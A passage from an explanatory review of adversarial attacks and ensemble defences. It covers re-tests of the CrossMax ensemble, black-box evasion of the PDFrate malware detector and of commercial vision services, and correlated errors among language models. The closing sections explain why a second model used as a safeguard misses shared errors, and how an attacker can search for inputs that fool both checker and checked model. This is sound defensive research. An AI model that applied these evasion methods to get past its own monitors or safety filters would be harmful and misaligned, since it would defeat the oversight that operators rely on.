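The ADP ensembles in the two papers were probably similar. Pang and colleagues reported 61.7% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.02, and *TRS* reported 58.8%. Their results under an attack by Carlini and Wagner were within a percentage point of each other. The large drop in accuracy under PGD therefore seems to come from the longer attack and not from a badly trained copy of the ensemble.

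Direct attacks succeeded, which shows that the GAL ensemble still had adversarial examples close to almost every image, so its protection depended on the attacker having a poor surrogate. This does not refute the claim about transfer attacks, because the GAL figures measure different things.

Warren He and colleagues argued in 2017 that combining weak defences does not produce a strong one. *CARE* (2024), reviewing ensembles for security applications, describes earlier work in which adaptive attackers easily created adversarial examples against ensembles, and concludes that it remains unclear whether combining models improves robustness. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles whose members each see a differently transformed copy of the image were less robust to adaptive attacks than expected. Also in 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen published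 defences, including ADP, and found ways round all of them.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The most detailed re-test concerns a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, which combines parts of a single network instead of separate networks. The defence gives the network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions. It also attaches a small classifier to each of several internal layers, so that each of these layers produces its own class scores.

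A rule called CrossMax combines these scores in a way that should stop one fooled layer from outweighing the rest. Suppose that three layers give classes A, B and C the following scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer 3, fooled | 1 | 11 | 0 |

The average scores for A, B and C are 4, 6 and 0.3, so averaging outputs B because of one very confident layer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from its row, which leaves (0, −1, −4), (0, −3, −6) and (−10, 0, −11). It then subtracts the highest value in each column, which changes only column C, to 0, −2 and −7. Finally, it takes the value at a fixed rank in each column, such as the second highest. The results are 0 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, so CrossMax outputs A.

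Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without any adversarial training. They also argued that their model was robust because changing a blank image to raise its score for a class such as "cat" produced an image that looked like a cat. Researchers had previously seen this property in robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and repeated the AutoAttack test (results are in the table of claims). They then checked whether that test could be trusted. In one check, they replaced the network's last layer with one that guarantees every input has an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but this one found only 60%.

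The cause was gradient masking. The random noise made the loss surface jagged, which hindered attacks that followed the gradient, and CrossMax made the gradient unreliable for finding the nearest adversarial examples. Attacks that allowed for both problems reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images, so these figures could be off by several points, but not by enough to support the claim. They conclude that recognisable perturbations are not reliable evidence of robustness.

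Fort discovered that a bug in the first version of the re-test allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The corrected attack is weaker but leads to the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program that has no information about the attack.

### Ensembles against one adversarially trained network

A defender with enough computation to run three networks could instead run one adversarially trained network about three times as large, so that single network is the fair comparison for a vote of three at prediction time. During training, however, adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs roughly eleven times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training, so it takes more computation than training three ordinary networks. The main results for ADP, GAL and TRS do not include a comparison using equal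 computation.

Results from separate papers allow a rough comparison between ensembles and a single adversarially trained network. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Its accuracy could only be higher at 0.02, the budget at which the TRS ensemble kept 15.1% and DVERGE 10.5%. The papers differ in training and in the exact attack, but those differences don't easily explain a 30-point gap when the single network faced the larger budget. The single network's robustness does come with lower accuracy on unaltered images.

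Diversity could still help adversarially trained networks. Pang and colleagues added ADP to an ensemble of them and raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under their ten-step attack with a budget of 0.02. Even with ADP, this 2019 ensemble was much less accurate than the single network that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained three years later, which was attacked with a larger budget. How the adversarial training was done seems to have mattered more than diversity. Size also helped, since Dbouk and Shanbhag's larger WideResNet reached 51.9%.

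According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), recent work on robust ensembles adds adversarial training against a variety of public models, or saves time by training on faster but weaker attacks. Training on weaker attacks needs particular care, because a test with equally weak attacks would not expose any masking it caused.

AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, when *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* described it as the one used by RobustBench, the reference ranking of robust image classifiers. An ensemble should at least score well against AutoAttack. The defence that Zhang and colleagues re-tested scored nearly 62% under AutoAttack, so an ensemble that adds randomness or combines scores in an unusual way also needs an adaptive test.

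The strongest recent claim for an ensemble comes from network intrusion detection. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports that transfer attacks succeeded 56% of the time against ordinary models, 25% against adversarially trained models and 3% against an adversarially trained ensemble. The ensemble used LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, which was already the most robust individual model after adversarial training. The 25% figure covers all the adversarially trained models together, so part of the improvement may come from picking the best type of model and not from combining several. Comparing the ensemble with one adversarially trained LightGBM model, under attacks built against each, would separate the two effects.

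## Attacks on systems in use

In laboratory tests of transfer, the researcher trains the target model and feeds altered inputs straight into it. An attacker on a working system may not know the training data, the features or the algorithm. The operator may resize an image before classifying it or run a second, undisclosed filter. The operator may also charge for queries, limit them or check for suspicious ones. Altered malware must still run, and an altered photograph usually has to look normal. Tests on real services give some idea of how much these obstacles protect a classifier.

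### A detector of malicious documents

PDFrate was an online service that scored PDF files for signs of malware. It used a random forest of 1,000 trees, and the score was the share of trees that voted "malicious". In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked the running service without access to its model. PDFrate's designers had described 135 of its 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and its training files were publicly available. The attackers could change 68 features, but for 33 of these they could only increase the value.

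The attackers added content that PDFrate counted but PDF readers ignore, so the malware still worked. An independent analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

The test used 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training data, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attacks, all but three scored 100%. One attack imitated the features of benign files, and the other followed the gradient of an RBF SVM while staying close to benign files. Attackers without the real training data collected similar files from a virus-scanning service and web searches. The table gives the median score after each attack.

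| What the attacker knew | Imitation | Gradient attack on an SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | 42% | 34% |
| Features and algorithm | 37% | not applicable |
| Features and training data | 28–42% | 29% |
| All three | 28% | not applicable |

Attackers could do most of the damage knowing just some of the features. Learning everything else lowered the median score by only six more points, from 34% to 28%. The surrogate SVM, trained on the substitute files, classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, yet attacks built on it changed about two thirds of the forest's votes on a typical file.

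Attackers could change a third of PDFrate's features, and the gradient attack typically changed about 45 of them. In Demontis and colleagues' malware experiments, the attacker could change a far smaller share. This may be why the forests in those experiments withstood attack while PDFrate's forest failed.

Attackers found it harder to predict their success without the training data. When they used the right algorithm but trained it on substitute files, their local copy of PDFrate gave the altered files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate itself gave them 37%. When they trained it on the real files, the medians were 29% and 28%. This difference would matter to an attacker who gets only one attempt.

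PDFrate has no published threshold for calling a file malicious. At a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the altered files would have passed in every attack except the imitation attack in which the attacker knew only the features. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also flag more harmless documents. Šrndić and Laskov report a false alarm rate of 7% under the best-informed attack.

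### A defence against the expected attack

Smutz and Stavrou, who designed PDFrate, had anticipated an attack that gives a malicious file's most important features random values typical of benign files. To defend against it, they proposed altering some of the malicious training examples in the same way. Šrndić and Laskov tested this defence on a local copy of PDFrate because they didn't know whether the online service used it.

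The defence worked well against the attack it was designed for, but accuracy fell below 10% against the imitation attack. Training on examples of the imitation attack restored accuracy, so the method can protect against an attack that the defender predicts correctly. The Ethereum classifiers that recovered after retraining were likewise tested only on the changes they had trained on.

The anticipated attack did serious damage when Šrndić and Laskov changed the lists of feature values directly, but it had little effect when they built actual PDF files. Changing one feature of a file often changes others. For example, lengthening the author's name makes the file larger, which shifts the relative position of everything in it. Only five of the ten most important features could be changed. An experiment that alters only feature lists can therefore make an attack look more dangerous than it is,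 and defenders may then prepare for the wrong attack.

PDFrate was a convenient target because it was a well-documented research system and its operators did not retrain it regularly. Šrndić and Laskov caution that their results cover only this system. They suggest keeping a critical share of the features secret or, as Globerson and Roweis had proposed, spreading the predictive weight over many features.

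### Hosted classifiers in 2016

Amazon and Google once offered services that built a classifier from a customer's data and used it to label new inputs. In the same paper as their transfer table for five algorithms, Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on each service, then attacked it as outsiders who could see only its labels. They trained a logistic regression copy of each classifier on its answers to 800 queries and used the copy to compute FGSM perturbations. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.2% of the altered images and Google's mislabelled 88.9%. When they chose the queries better and used 2,000 of them, Google's rate rose to 97.7%.

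These rates include the roughly 8% of digits that both classifiers got wrong without any attack. The perturbations were also large, at 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. According to Amazon's documentation, its service used logistic regression, which in the laboratory tests was the algorithm most vulnerable to attacks crafted on models of the same type. Google had not disclosed its method.

Papernot and colleagues then retrained the Google classifier with adversarial examples added to its training data. The attacker could still fool it by training a new copy, a neural network, on its answers. Examples made with this copy fooled the retrained classifier 94.2% of the time when the copy was trained on 800 answers, and 100% of the time when it was trained on 6,400.

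Some algorithms are harder to copy than others. In laboratory tests with 3,600 queries, a neural network trained to copy another model matched 77% to 83% of its labels when that model was a neural network, a logistic regression, an SVM or a nearest-neighbour classifier, but only 49% when it was a decision tree. The decision tree was still the easiest target for attacks built on other models.

In the experiment, keeping a model secret offered little protection when the model solved a simple task and answered hundreds of queries. But Papernot and colleagues had trained the hosted classifiers themselves, so they knew the exact task, the labels and the input format. Someone attacking a service that a company trained for the public has less information.

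### Commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested image services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun). They paired each of nine attack algorithms with each of 20 surrogates, which differed in architecture, depth and training. They used each of the 180 combinations to alter the same 200 photographs of ten kinds of object. In a second experiment, they used 200 photographs of faces and had three of the services classify the person's gender.

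Even deciding what counted as an error was difficult, because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and these labels don't match the surrogate's. For a picture of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues listed acceptable labels for each object by hand and ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, or below 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. They counted an attack as successful if no acceptable label remained.

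The first column of figures below gives the average success rate of attacks built on the ResNet family of surrogates. The second gives the share of the attack images for which the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate, even if it also returned a correct one. The third comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Correct label lost | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Correct label lost, random noise |
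|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The same images were more than three times as likely to succeed against Google as against AWS or Aliyun. Thresholds can't fully explain this, because Google and AWS had the same one, as did Baidu and Aliyun. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't explain it either, since it was similar across the four services. In the gender experiment, AWS was the most robust, and the order of Baidu and Aliyun depended on whether the original face was male or female. Mao and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the companies.

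The study also measured how much each factor affected the attacks' success. For lost labels, the identity of the service accounted for about 64% of the variation in success rates, and the attack algorithm for another 24%. The surrogate's training accounted for about one percentage point, and its depth for almost nothing. An attacker therefore gained much more from choosing the right algorithm than from improving the surrogate. Because the services are closed, the study could not determine what made one more robust than another.

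### Which laboratory findings carried over

The single-step attack FGSM did better than its iterated version, as it had in several laboratory studies. FGSM's success rate was about seven percentage points above average, while the rate for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation, was about five points below average.

The size of the perturbations may explain much of this. Every fixed-budget attack could change each pixel by up to 0.1, but FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount, so its perturbations have a large L2 length. The correlation between L2 length and the rate of lost labels was above 0.8, compared with at most 0.41 for L∞. Mao and colleagues then tried random noise that moved every pixel up or down by 0.1, redrawing it until it fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times.

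This noise, which used no gradient, beat the average attack on every service. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it also beat FGSM, which succeeded about 30% of the time against Google and 14% against AWS. Many of the successes may therefore come from degraded images rather than from weaknesses that the surrogate and the service share. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that people could sometimes see the noise at this budget. They did not report testing noise that had not been checked against a surrogate, which would have shown how much the surrogate contributed.

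Several other findings did not carry over:

- Demontis and colleagues had recommended simple surrogates. Against the commercial services, the depth of a ResNet surrogate made no difference on objects. Among four networks of another family, VGG, the second deepest did best, by about eight points. The two studies define simplicity differently, however, since Demontis and colleagues varied regularisation and not depth.
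- Earlier work had found VGG networks to be the best surrogates. No architecture was best overall against the services.
- Earlier work had also found that attacks aimed at one particular wrong label almost never transfer. The services returned the surrogate's wrong label in 3% to 10% of cases. This is still a low rate, and it was no higher for the attacks that aimed at a chosen label.
- Raising the surrogate's score for the wrong label further above the others did not reliably help. The gap between the probabilities calculated from those scores was a better guide.

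Training a surrogate on a larger collection of photographs first made it about five points more accurate, and presumably more like a commercial model. For images of objects, this made the services slightly more likely to give the surrogate's wrong label, but slightly less likely to stop giving the correct one. A single measure of similarity between models can't explain both effects.

### Errors that language models share

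Operators of language models often use one provider's model to check another's, assuming that the two will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by comparing models' answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, using 71 models from the public leaderboard Helm and 349 from HuggingFace's. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

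Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often agree on them too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed.

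How much each factor mattered depended on the leaderboard. On Helm, according to the published regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, 14 points more than an average pair. Coming from the same company added two points. On HuggingFace, high accuracy added five points, a shared company seven, and a shared architecture eight. Choosing a checker from another company therefore helps, but the benefit may be small if both models are among the best available.

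Different brand names don't guarantee different models. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Later studies also found similar errors across models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, 15 models that were each 70% accurate would have reached about 95% by majority vote.

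At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The paper interprets this as the group "knowing" the answer, but the figure is weak evidence of knowledge because if all 15 guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different providers. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Some of this correlation may come from the events rather than the models. If two forecasters both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical whichever way it lands, although neither has made a mistake.

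### A second provider's model as a safeguard

Suppose an operator also sends every question to a second model and flags any disagreement. The first model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and the second is wrong on 12 of those 20. If they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, as on Helm, about seven errors will go unflagged. If the second model failed independently on 20% of questions and chose at random among three wrong answers, only about one would. The safeguard catches about 13 of the 20 errors, but an operator who assumed independence would expect it to catch nearly all of them.

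Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models. A weak checker can therefore reject correct answers as well as miss errors.

Many safeguards only decide whether to allow or block a request. Each request then has only one possible wrong answer, so two models that both fail on it always agree. The important figure is therefore how often the second model fails on inputs that get past the first, which agreement on multiple-choice questions doesn't measure.

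These studies also measured ordinary mistakes, not ones caused by deliberate attacks. Shared mistakes suggest that two models have learned similar patterns, which may make attacks more likely to transfer, but the task with the two central pixels shows that this doesn't always follow. Low transfer between two models doesn't guarantee safety either, because an attacker who knows about the safeguard can search for an input that fools both, as happened with the DVERGE networks. An operator should therefore test the two models together, on the operator's own task, with attacks designed to defeat both.
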